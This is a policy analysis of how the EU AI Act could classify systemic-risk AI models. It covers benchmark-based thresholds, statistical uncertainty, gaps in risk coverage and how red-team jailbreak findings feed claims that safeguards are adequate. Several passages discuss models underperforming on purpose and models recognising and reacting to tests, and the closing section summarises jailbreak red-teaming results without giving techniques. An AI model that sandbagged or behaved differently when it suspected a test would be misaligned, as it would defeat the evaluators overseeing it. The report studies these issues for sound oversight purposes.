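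Kearns (2026) analysed a large public collection of results in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and found that the first component tends to act as a proxy for model size, and that the method treats measurement error as ability. The second problem matters for the 33 models because several of their scores come from tests that clearly failed.

### Models near the line

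A model can also end up on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens, so this report calculates the figures below from their published scores. The calculation uses the usual standard error for GPT-4o's score on each benchmark, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of similar questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error | Weight | Effect on combined score |
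|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 0.004 | 2.60 | 0.010 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 0.035 | 3.27 | 0.115 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 0.014 | 2.30 | 0.032 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.023 | 1.98 | 0.046 |

If the four errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared effects, or about 0.13. GPT-4o's 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.74 to 1.24. GPQA-diamond contributes four fifths of the combined variance because it has few questions and the largest weight.

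Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, is 0.05 below the threshold, and Qwen2.5-72B, from China's Alibaba, is 0.12 above it. Both gaps are smaller than one standard error. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put Mistral Large above the threshold, and about seven fewer would have put Qwen below it. A model with a true score of 0.94 would score above the threshold roughly one time in three.

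If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the trigger should be about 0.83 instead of 0.99, which would put Mistral Large in the class. The early cut-offs also need a margin, because a model exactly as capable as GPT-4o would score below 40% on GPQA-diamond in about 13% of single runs.

The Act refers to capabilities, so the 198 questions matter only as a sample of what a model can do, even though every model answers the same ones. A regulator could instead define the legal category as performance on exactly those questions.

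The shared questions do help with comparisons. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing two models question by question, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The paper shows that this pairing reduces the error whenever the models' results are correlated. When Qwen and GPT-4o are treated separately, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.19. A correlation of 0.5 between their results would reduce it to 0.13, which is still larger than the gap between their scores. Distinguishing the two models at the usual 95% level would take a correlation of about 0.9. Pairing also requires the results for each question, which a provider who reports four percentages has not supplied.

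Averaging repeated runs would reduce the error somewhat, and the proposal asks for three runs on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro. If question difficulty is spread evenly, as in an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, three runs cut the variance by four ninths, and the combined standard error falls to about 0.10. More runs could not bring it below about 0.07, because the error from having few questions would remain. If the science test had 1,000 questions of the same difficulty, the combined standard error would be about 0.08 with a single run.

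Cost, however, favors smaller tests. The authors suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days, so they propose a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At a success rate of 50%, a 50-task test has a standard error of seven percentage points, twice that of GPQA-diamond.

The study's robustness tests look more reassuring. The authors added random noise to the scores, removed benchmarks and removed models, and compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Tau was 0.97 with noise of 0.025 on each benchmark and between 0.91 and 0.93 when any one benchmark was removed. The authors concluded the method was robust enough for practical purposes, though they called the analysis preliminary.

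Those figures average over all 33 models, which form 528 pairs. A tau of 0.97 means nine pairs changed order. Most of the others were never likely to change, because the list runs from old Llama 2 models to o3-mini, and Epoch AI notes that models released far apart in time fall in a similar order on almost any benchmark. The legal classification depends only on the 32 pairs that include the reference model, and in practice on the few models close to it.

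The proposal describes noise of 0.025 as a big perturbation. After weighting, it moves the combined score by about 0.13, the same as the ordinary sampling error. Removing a benchmark also affects models near the threshold more than the averages suggest. With the other weights unchanged, Mistral Large overtakes GPT-4o if the regulator drops MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond or HumanEval, and Qwen falls below GPT-4o if the regulator drops MATH-level-5. Removing any one of these four benchmarks changes the category of at least one model. A better robustness test would report how often each model near the threshold changes category.

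### Failed tests and deliberate ones

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, ranks 31st of the 33 models. Its score of −2.66 is about 4.5 below DeepSeek-V3's. The authors explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. The formula converted these failures to finish within the token limit into a very low capability score.

Other rows look wrong too. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 0.027 on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would get about 0.10, yet it scored 0.805 on HumanEval. Llama-2-7B has a higher mathematics score than o1-preview, possibly because the researchers filled a few gaps in the data with statistical estimates. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures and say a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous, so it would be unfair to judge the method by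 R1's score. Still, a regulator who received only the final number could not spot the problem with that score, which the share of unfinished answers would make obvious.

The proposal's remedy is a fixed test procedure. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, models would reason step by step, receive no worked examples and use the same randomness setting. The regulator could supply the test software. This would remove much of the variation between providers, but the listed settings do not include a limit on answer length, the setting that spoiled R1's result.

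Hobbhahn and colleagues also consider two ways a provider could cause such a failure on purpose: training the model to do badly on the benchmarks, and testing a capable model with weak elicitation. They would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got substantially better results with the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's results would count. Hidden test questions could provide a further check. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers read the same scores.

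Reputation is probably the weakest of these protections, because a provider can advertise a high score from an elaborate set-up and submit a lower one from the plain official procedure without breaking any rule. The regulator's right to retest is much stronger, provided it has the staff and access to use it. Fixed procedures also make it harder to repeat a test until it gives a low score. For a model like Qwen, if question difficulty is evenly spread, five single-run attempts would produce at least one score below the threshold about half the time. If each attempt must average three runs, the chance falls to about one in six.

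Most of these measures assume that the provider is the one cheating. If a model recognises a benchmark and underperforms even though no one trained it to, there may be no whistleblower or suspicious training data. Hidden questions would help only if the model did not recognise them as a test.

None of this makes written judgement safer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that developers can game a concrete metric, but less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Their argument is about pretraining loss, but it seems to apply to benchmark scores too.

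### Two thresholds that disagree

The compute threshold and the proposed capability threshold are both meant to identify the most advanced models, but they classify some models differently. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the reported training compute of two models in the sample.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Combined score | Above 0.99? |
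|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

Llama took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored 1.3 lower. That gap is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Erben and colleagues had warned that some high-compute models may pose little concern and some low-compute models may pose significant risk. Part of the disagreement between the compute and score thresholds depends on which reference model is used. If the score threshold were set at o1-preview's 2.79, DeepSeek-V3 would be below both thresholds, but Llama would still be above the compute threshold and below the score threshold.

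The mathematics of the method explains why this happens. Ruan and colleagues model the capability of a family of related models as

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b

where a and b differ from family to family. Within a family, more compute reliably brings a higher score. The three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, scored −1.80, −0.02 and 0.52. Between families, one developer may get far more out of the same computation than another, and a compute threshold cannot register that difference.

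The capability score can be wrong when it disagrees with the compute total, because a developer can raise benchmark scores by training on similar questions, which barely changes that total. But the gap here is large and appears on all four benchmarks, so I expect most of it to be real.

How the Commission combined the two thresholds would matter as much as where it set them. Both models would carry the extra duties if crossing either threshold were enough, but neither would if a model had to cross both. The first option fits the recital's idea of benchmarks as a supplement. A third option would keep compute as the trigger and use the capability score when a provider contests the presumption, as Meta might have done for Llama. That would relieve outdated models of the extra duties but would not extend those duties to DeepSeek-V3.

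Benchmarks can't give regulators the early notice that compute does, but regulators can run them on a released model without knowing how it was trained. Rahman estimates that a developer could reach 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware spread over 34 small sites, each below the size at which the strictest published proposal would require registration. A regulator unaware of that training run could still test the model after its release.

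### Saturated benchmarks and a moving line

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated, and replace it, once the three most capable models were within one percentage point of the maximum. In 2025 they thought HumanEval might already be saturated and MMLU-Pro nearly saturated, while GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 still had room for higher scores.

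All four benchmarks have since stopped being useful for comparing frontier models. In the authors' data, o3-mini had already reached 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 on MATH-level-5. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, listed MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and a 500-question version of MATH as legacy evaluations and no longer included HumanEval among its tests. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

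The one-point rule may detect saturation too late. On GPQA-diamond, one percentage point is about two questions. If the answer key is wrong on more than two questions, an excellent model may never score within one point of 100%, and the benchmark would stay in use after it stopped being informative. The proposal allows the regulator to lower the ceiling for this reason, which brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that a formula is supposed to avoid.

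Saturation is less of a problem for a low threshold than for a high one. A model that gets 95% on all four benchmarks is clearly above GPT-4o, even if the benchmarks can't distinguish it from its rivals. But a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to keep rising. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a combined score of 4.90, and o3-mini had reached 3.11 by early 2025. As the threshold approaches the maximum, which models are above it depends on a few ambiguous questions.

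For this reason, the authors recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and test procedures every six months with help from an expert group. This schedule suits the pace of the field, but it makes the rule less predictable, and predictability is one of the main advantages of a fixed rule. A developer planning a release a year ahead would not know which tests will apply or what score will trigger the duties. Each new set of benchmarks also produces a new scale, so a score of 0.99 under one set can't be compared with a score under the next. After each change, the regulator would have to retest the reference model or choose another.

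The Epoch Capabilities Index instead places old and new benchmarks on one continuous scale, using models tested on several of them to estimate how difficult each benchmark is. Epoch AI also publishes the uncertainty in its scores. It gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so a threshold between the two scores would separate the models with less certainty than the scores alone suggest.

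The index would still give a low value to a highly specialised model, even one that was very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. A regulator using the index would have to fix the values on a set date. Otherwise, a provider whose model is near the threshold could gain or lose legal duties because of another provider's benchmark results.

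## What benchmarks cover and what the law asks about

A combined benchmark score can help decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, but it gives little idea of what harm the model might do. Article 55 of the AI Act, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes, addresses that harm by requiring providers of models in the class to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act doesn't name the tests. Much of the detail is in the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote. Signing it is voluntary, and providers can comply another way, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes.

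### The Code's four risks

Signatories must look for systemic risks of any kind, and they must always assess these four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier to bring about, or much worse.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
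- Harmful manipulation: the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

This list is narrower than the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that the four categories barely mention those rights, except in the category on manipulation.

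An appendix to the Code also lists 14 capabilities (things a model can do, such as evading human oversight) and 10 propensities (things it tends to do, such as making up facts) as possible sources of systemic risk. It does not specify which of them contribute to which of the four risks.

### Sorting 194,955 questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how many questions in popular benchmarks bear on these capabilities and propensities. They took five benchmarks from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions from experts. Of the 194,955 questions in the six benchmarks, almost 60% come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 30% from BBQ, a test of social bias.

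Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled every question by which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities it tested, and a question could get several labels. The study omits one capability that the final Code lists, the capacity to cause serious infringements of fundamental rights, and merges two kinds of misalignment.

Gemini most often applied the labels for three propensities: hallucination (104,640 times), discriminatory bias (56,249) and unreliable performance (36,258). It applied fewer than 12,000 capability labels in total, 81% of them for handling several media, such as text and images. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, 17 concerned CBRN capabilities and 5 concerned autonomy. Gemini found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automating AI research.

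Prandi and colleagues then added up the labels they considered relevant to each of the four risks. The last column below gives the count from the same data without the loosely related labels.

| Risk | Related labels | As a share of all questions | Labels that address the danger directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
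| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 |

The 88.2% for manipulation overstates coverage, because nearly all of it comes from questions about hallucination and bias. Asking a model for the capital of Australia may reveal hallucination, but it doesn't test whether the model could persuade thousands of people not to vote. Questions about manipulation, persuasion or deception make up 0.3% of the total.

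To check Gemini's labels, experts classified a sample of 597 questions by hand. Gemini's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for the common categories, but the sample provides almost no evidence about the rare ones. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN, a sample of that size has roughly a 5% chance of containing even one.

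At least one result looks wrong. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and the same number as tests of hallucination. The exam is academic and includes many mathematics questions, so it is hard to see how three quarters of it could reveal harmful tendencies. These doubtful labels account for more than half of the CBRN total in the table.

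The MMLU count also seems inflated. The exam has about 14,000 test questions, but the study's figure of 115,700 matches the full public download, which is mostly training material for models. Neither problem counts in the benchmarks' favor, since extra questions and generous labels would tend to make coverage look better than it is.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. Prandi and colleagues analysed six benchmarks but left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test on their own list of tests that OpenAI and Anthropic report. They also left out coding benchmarks and the private tests that companies run themselves or commission from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They argue that confidential tests do nothing for public accountability, which is a fair complaint about disclosure but doesn't show that nobody tests for these risks. The study is strong evidence that a provider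 could not cover the Code's four risks with these six benchmarks, but it only weakly indicates how much testing the companies do.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Anyone who counts benchmark questions by topic assumes that a question labelled "misalignment" tests misalignment. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues warn that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, and policy built on it may lack a sound basis.

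Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent in *Bench-2-CoP* come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories. A model could get them all right and still ignore its user's instructions. MMLU's 6,649 "multimodal" questions describe diagrams in words, so a model that cannot process images can answer them. Most of the hallucination questions also come from MMLU, because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. This treats a model that doesn't know something the same as one that invents a convincing falsehood. TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, is a better test, but it has only 790 questions.

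Safety tests have a related problem, which researchers call "safetywashing". According to work that Prandi and colleagues cite, general capability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks. A developer could then report progress on safety after only training a more capable model.

These problems extend beyond the six old benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarking's shortcomings. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), which summarises their paper, raises particular concern about tests of high-impact capabilities, safety and systemic risks, the subjects on which the AI Act needs evidence.

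A test meant to rule out a danger has to meet a stricter condition. Success on the test must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. If a model fails a test of writing malicious software, that is reassuring only if an attacker needs the model to write such software. An attacker who can use the model to trick employees into revealing their passwords may not need it to. As with elicitation, the assumption that the tested skill is necessary is hardest to justify for a model acting on its own, because it might find ways to cause harm that no human has considered.

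### A full file with a risk missing

Under the *Code of Practice*, a provider must send the AI Office a report on its model before release. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain how the provider ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities.

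A provider that ran the six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* could report 194,955 graded answers, document its methods in full and attach 30 samples. Even if all of this were accurate, the AI Office would learn nothing about whether the model can evade oversight or copy itself. Extensive testing can therefore satisfy a documentation duty without measuring the named risk.

This provider would still be in breach of the Code, which separately requires evaluations appropriate to each risk and a justification for judging that risk acceptable. But it is much easier for an official to check the description of a test than to notice that a test is missing. A one-page grid, with the risk scenarios down the side and the tests across the top, would make the gaps obvious. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including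 the assumption that they have considered every relevant route to harm. Outside experts would review the justifications.

Coverage also matters because the Code lets some benchmark results reduce a provider's duties. A provider can skip independent external evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The provider must also have no reason to foresee a materially different risk scenario or a material increase in risk. If the benchmarks measure little of the risk, equal scores are poor evidence of equal danger, and the case for skipping external evaluation has to rest mostly on the other conditions.

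### Newer tests

Newer tests target the four risks more directly. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a Joint Research Centre study edited by Fernandez Llorca and colleagues, describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature. Meta's CyberSecEval, for example, covers offensive hacking skills and several kinds of attack. Work on CBRN tests is under way, while tests of manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

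The early-stage tests show how hard construct validity is to achieve. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money, which is quite different from manipulating an electorate. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This measures how much a model can do alone, but not whether it would resist correction.

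In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks. They tested 18 models on rewritten versions of each item, because the originals may have leaked into training data. Four kinds of rewriting changed features such as the wording or framing, and a fifth placed the request in a simulated workplace with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish the task. Scoring each item by the worst response instead of the average lowered the models' safety scores by 14 to 37 points.

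Some of that drop would occur even if rewriting made no difference. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of responding safely to each version, independently of its other responses. Its average score is 80, but its worst-case score is 33, because it responds safely to all five versions only 33% of the time (0.8^5). The worst case is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker can rephrase a request until it works. The average may be the better guide for an accident that needs one particular failure.

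The index has about a thousand items, compared with nearly 200,000 in the six older benchmarks, but it is much more informative about the four risks. It still depends on its creators' judgement about which benchmark belongs under which risk. A human reviewer found that 83% of a sample of rewritten items preserved the original harm, and that manipulation items did so least often. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

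### From the test to the world

Even a well-chosen test takes place in an artificial setting. The Code therefore requires external validity, meaning that results must be a reasonable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Providers can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.

A particular threat to external validity is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were evaluations. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its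 predecessors.

Models may tell tests from real use partly by surface differences. About three quarters of the evaluation transcripts were chat-style, many of them short questions and answers, while real use included a larger share of long coding sessions. A model could do fairly well by distinguishing these formats. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that models' ability to detect a test can differ substantially from their tendency to behave differently in one.

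If a model does act on its suspicion, its test results could be wrong in either direction. The model might behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. It might hide an ability or exploit the test to get a higher score. A safety margin of the kind described earlier is hard to set when nobody knows the direction or size of the error.

Developers often monitor how frequently a model mentions being tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam did so about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use, with jailbreak tests (attempts to get round its safeguards) as the exception. The report cautions that when a model doesn't mention being tested, this is not evidence that it is unaware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution with its finding that, in all six models examined,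 a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity.

A test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A model asked to make a high-stakes decision may reasonably suspect a test, since few people yet give models such tasks. If the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by fake-looking files or an implausible company is more damaging, because the real setting would not contain those clues. Testers can reduce it by building more realistic environments.

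Practical obstacles create another gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But how much this raises the risk of an attack remains substantially uncertain, because making a biological or chemical weapon involves other difficulties.

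Data from actual use can narrow both gaps. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office explained how such data can complement pre-release tests at a July 2026 meeting with the Code's signatories. But the data arrive too late for the first release decision, and rare catastrophic misuse may never show up in them.

### Two triggers

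Vanschoren proposes using safety benchmarks earlier, when the Commission decides which models belong in the systemic-risk class. One trigger would be general capability, which could be measured by the combined score from the previous section. The other would be a demonstrated tendency towards specific harms, so a model with mediocre general scores could still attract attention if it readily helps with cyberattacks.

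To limit costs, testing would have two tiers. All general-purpose models would undergo cheap capability tests and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those intended for sensitive areas such as medical diagnosis, would also undergo detailed safety tests. The rest would generally be exempt from the second tier unless their first-tier results raised concerns.

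The tiers partly defeat the purpose of the second trigger. A model with modest general ability but unusual knowledge of dangerous biology could pass through the first tier unnoticed, because that tier has no CBRN test. The exception for sensitive areas would apply only if someone knew what the model was for. The first tier also relies on quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, the two areas where Vanschoren considers testing least developed. Adding a short CBRN and cyber screen to the first tier would fix the first problem with modest extra effort, but the second requires better tests for manipulation and loss of control.

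### How much testing is enough

The AI Office cannot demand every available test, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) turn the three legal parts of proportionality into questions about a test. Several of them work at the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre but write in a personal capacity.

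A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, relate closely to a specific risk scenario and follow sound measurement practice. Under these criteria, most of the questions in *Bench-2-CoP* would not count as evidence on cyber offence, no matter how many of them a provider ran.

A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. If two tests are equally informative and one costs half as much, the regulator should not require the more expensive one. Several tests can meet this standard, since a more burdensome test may also be more informative.

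When balancing, the regulator chooses among the remaining options by asking whether the extra information justifies the extra burden, given how dangerous the model seems so far and how large the provider is.

Mougan and colleagues apply this to an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model the code segments that contain the flaws. BountyBench is closer to the work of security professionals but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three pass the necessity comparison. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if its results or other evidence suggest higher risk.

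Starting with the easy test makes sense because failing it is more informative than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones pass the easy test. A model that fails then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, and testing could reasonably stop. A model that passes has about a 21% chance, which is too high to ignore but doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, so it goes on to a harder test.

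Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance can cause the screen to miss dangerous models. If only 60% of dangerous models pass, the chance that a failing model is dangerous rises from 1% to about 7%. The screen needs careful elicitation even though it is cheap, because models that fail it are not tested further.

The method structures the decision but does not set the quantities. Mougan and colleagues say researchers still have to work out the minimum information a suitable test must provide and how to tell when two tests are equally informative. They expect the final balance to require a value judgement. In line with the EU's precautionary principle, they give considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

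The value judgement is likely to be most contentious over provider size. A test that costs Google little could strain a start-up, so proportionality favours asking less of the start-up. But a model that can help with a serious cyberattack is just as dangerous whoever built it. Vanschoren recommends shared testing infrastructure, which would ease the conflict by making the test cheaper without lowering the standard of evidence.

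## How red-team findings become a claim that safeguards are adequate

A developer can release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards keep ordinary users from reaching them. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners because of its hacking skills, but it has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI did the same in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Both decisions depended heavily on how hard the safeguards were to get past, and much of the evidence on that came from red-teaming.

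### What a red team finds

A red team mainly produces a list of jailbreaks, or ways round the safeguards. A good record also includes how serious each jailbreak is, how much work it took to find, and what the team didn't try. A team that spends a week on cyberattacks learns very little about biological misuse. The effort needed can also vary widely by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that on one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

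Severity is harder to record than time. A jailbreak may unlock a single borderline answer or, if it is "universal", a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic says there is no agreed scale for comparing jailbreaks, and has drafted one for cybersecurity with five levels, each several times more serious than the last. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

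On this scale, the same model output can be serious one year and harmless a few years later. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools available at the time.

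### What the rules ask for

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate systemic-risk models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". *Recital 114* of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that providers should evaluate a model in particular before it first goes on the market. A provider whose red team breaks the model in ten minutes can meet the testing duty by documenting that result. The provider must also mitigate the risk, but the Act sets no failure rate or number of hours at which safeguards count as adequate.

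OpenAI's safety framework calls for a conclusion about the safeguards themselves. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, the company wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". An official can check whether a provider has run and documented a test, but judging whether safeguards are sufficient requires predicting what attackers will manage to do. Company frameworks rarely give a measurable threshold for sufficiency.

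In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic comes close to claiming that Fable 5's safeguards are adequate. It expects the model's classifiers, automated filters that block suspicious requests, to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it doesn't define "hold up".

### No failures in 300 attempts

One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. A series of failed attempts proves much less, and a simple calculation shows how much less.

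Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of getting through, and no attempt affects the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)^n

If safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, a red team that makes 300 independent attempts still has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. Statisticians conventionally treat anything less likely than that as implausible, so after 300 attempts without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 1%. For any large number of attempts n without a failure, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

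After 300 attempts with no successful attack, a success rate of up to about 1% remains plausible, which would mean about ten successes in the next 1,000 attempts. An attacker may need only one success, and at a rate of 1%, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Lowering the highest plausible rate to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts with no successes.

The rule suits a factory that tests randomly chosen light bulbs, but attackers study each refusal, change their approach and tell each other what works. Once they find a technique that works, they can usually repeat it until the developer blocks it. In 1,000 attempts, they might fail on the first 900 and then succeed on most of the rest, rather than having ten successes scattered throughout.

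Testers' attempts aren't independent either. Anthropic's private bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, had received 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, none of them successful. By the rule of three, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%. But if those submissions were variations on only 50 different ideas, the effective sample size would be closer to 50, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

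Two tests of Fable 5's final launch safeguards show how much it matters whether testers can adapt their attacks. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on harmful single-question requests about hacking, and the model complied with none. AISI's red team, which was free to develop its own methods, got answers to such questions within a few hours. The two teams may have used different questions, but an official who saw only the first result would think the safeguards were much stronger than one who saw both. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) draws a similar lesson from Google DeepMind's work on malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It argues that tests with fixed attacks can create false confidence before anyone has written a public claim.

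### Fable 5: from "a few hours" to "extremely difficult"

In the system card, Anthropic describes several tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. They differed in their target, effort and result.

| Tester | Target | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step actions |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
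| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier technique, about five more seeking a universal one | One serious task and several simpler ones completed, no universal jailbreak |

AISI's result is the most informative of these because it comes from expert attackers working on the safeguards that Anthropic released. After the first few hours, the team spent about two more days trying to extend its jailbreak to longer tasks, in which the model acts through software tools. The team sometimes got the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. When Anthropic released the model, AISI was still modifying the attack and thought the changes might make it succeed.

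In the executive summary of the same document, Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic's launch announcement goes further, calling them "now robust enough for a general release". The announcement no longer mentions the few hours, the partial success or the unfinished test.

The summary is defensible if "breaking" means getting reliable help with a complete cyberattack. If it means getting any prohibited answer, a few hours of expert work is hard to call extremely difficult. The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's expectation that the safeguards would hold up for several days. Depending on the definition, the safeguards either failed on the first day or had not fully failed when Anthropic published.

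Critics of Anthropic should not rely too heavily on the few hours either. AISI warned that it had a compressed schedule and was adapting its methods to a new kind of task, so the time taken doesn't measure Fable 5's relative robustness and can't be compared with results from AISI's tests of other models. That caveat is also missing from the summary.

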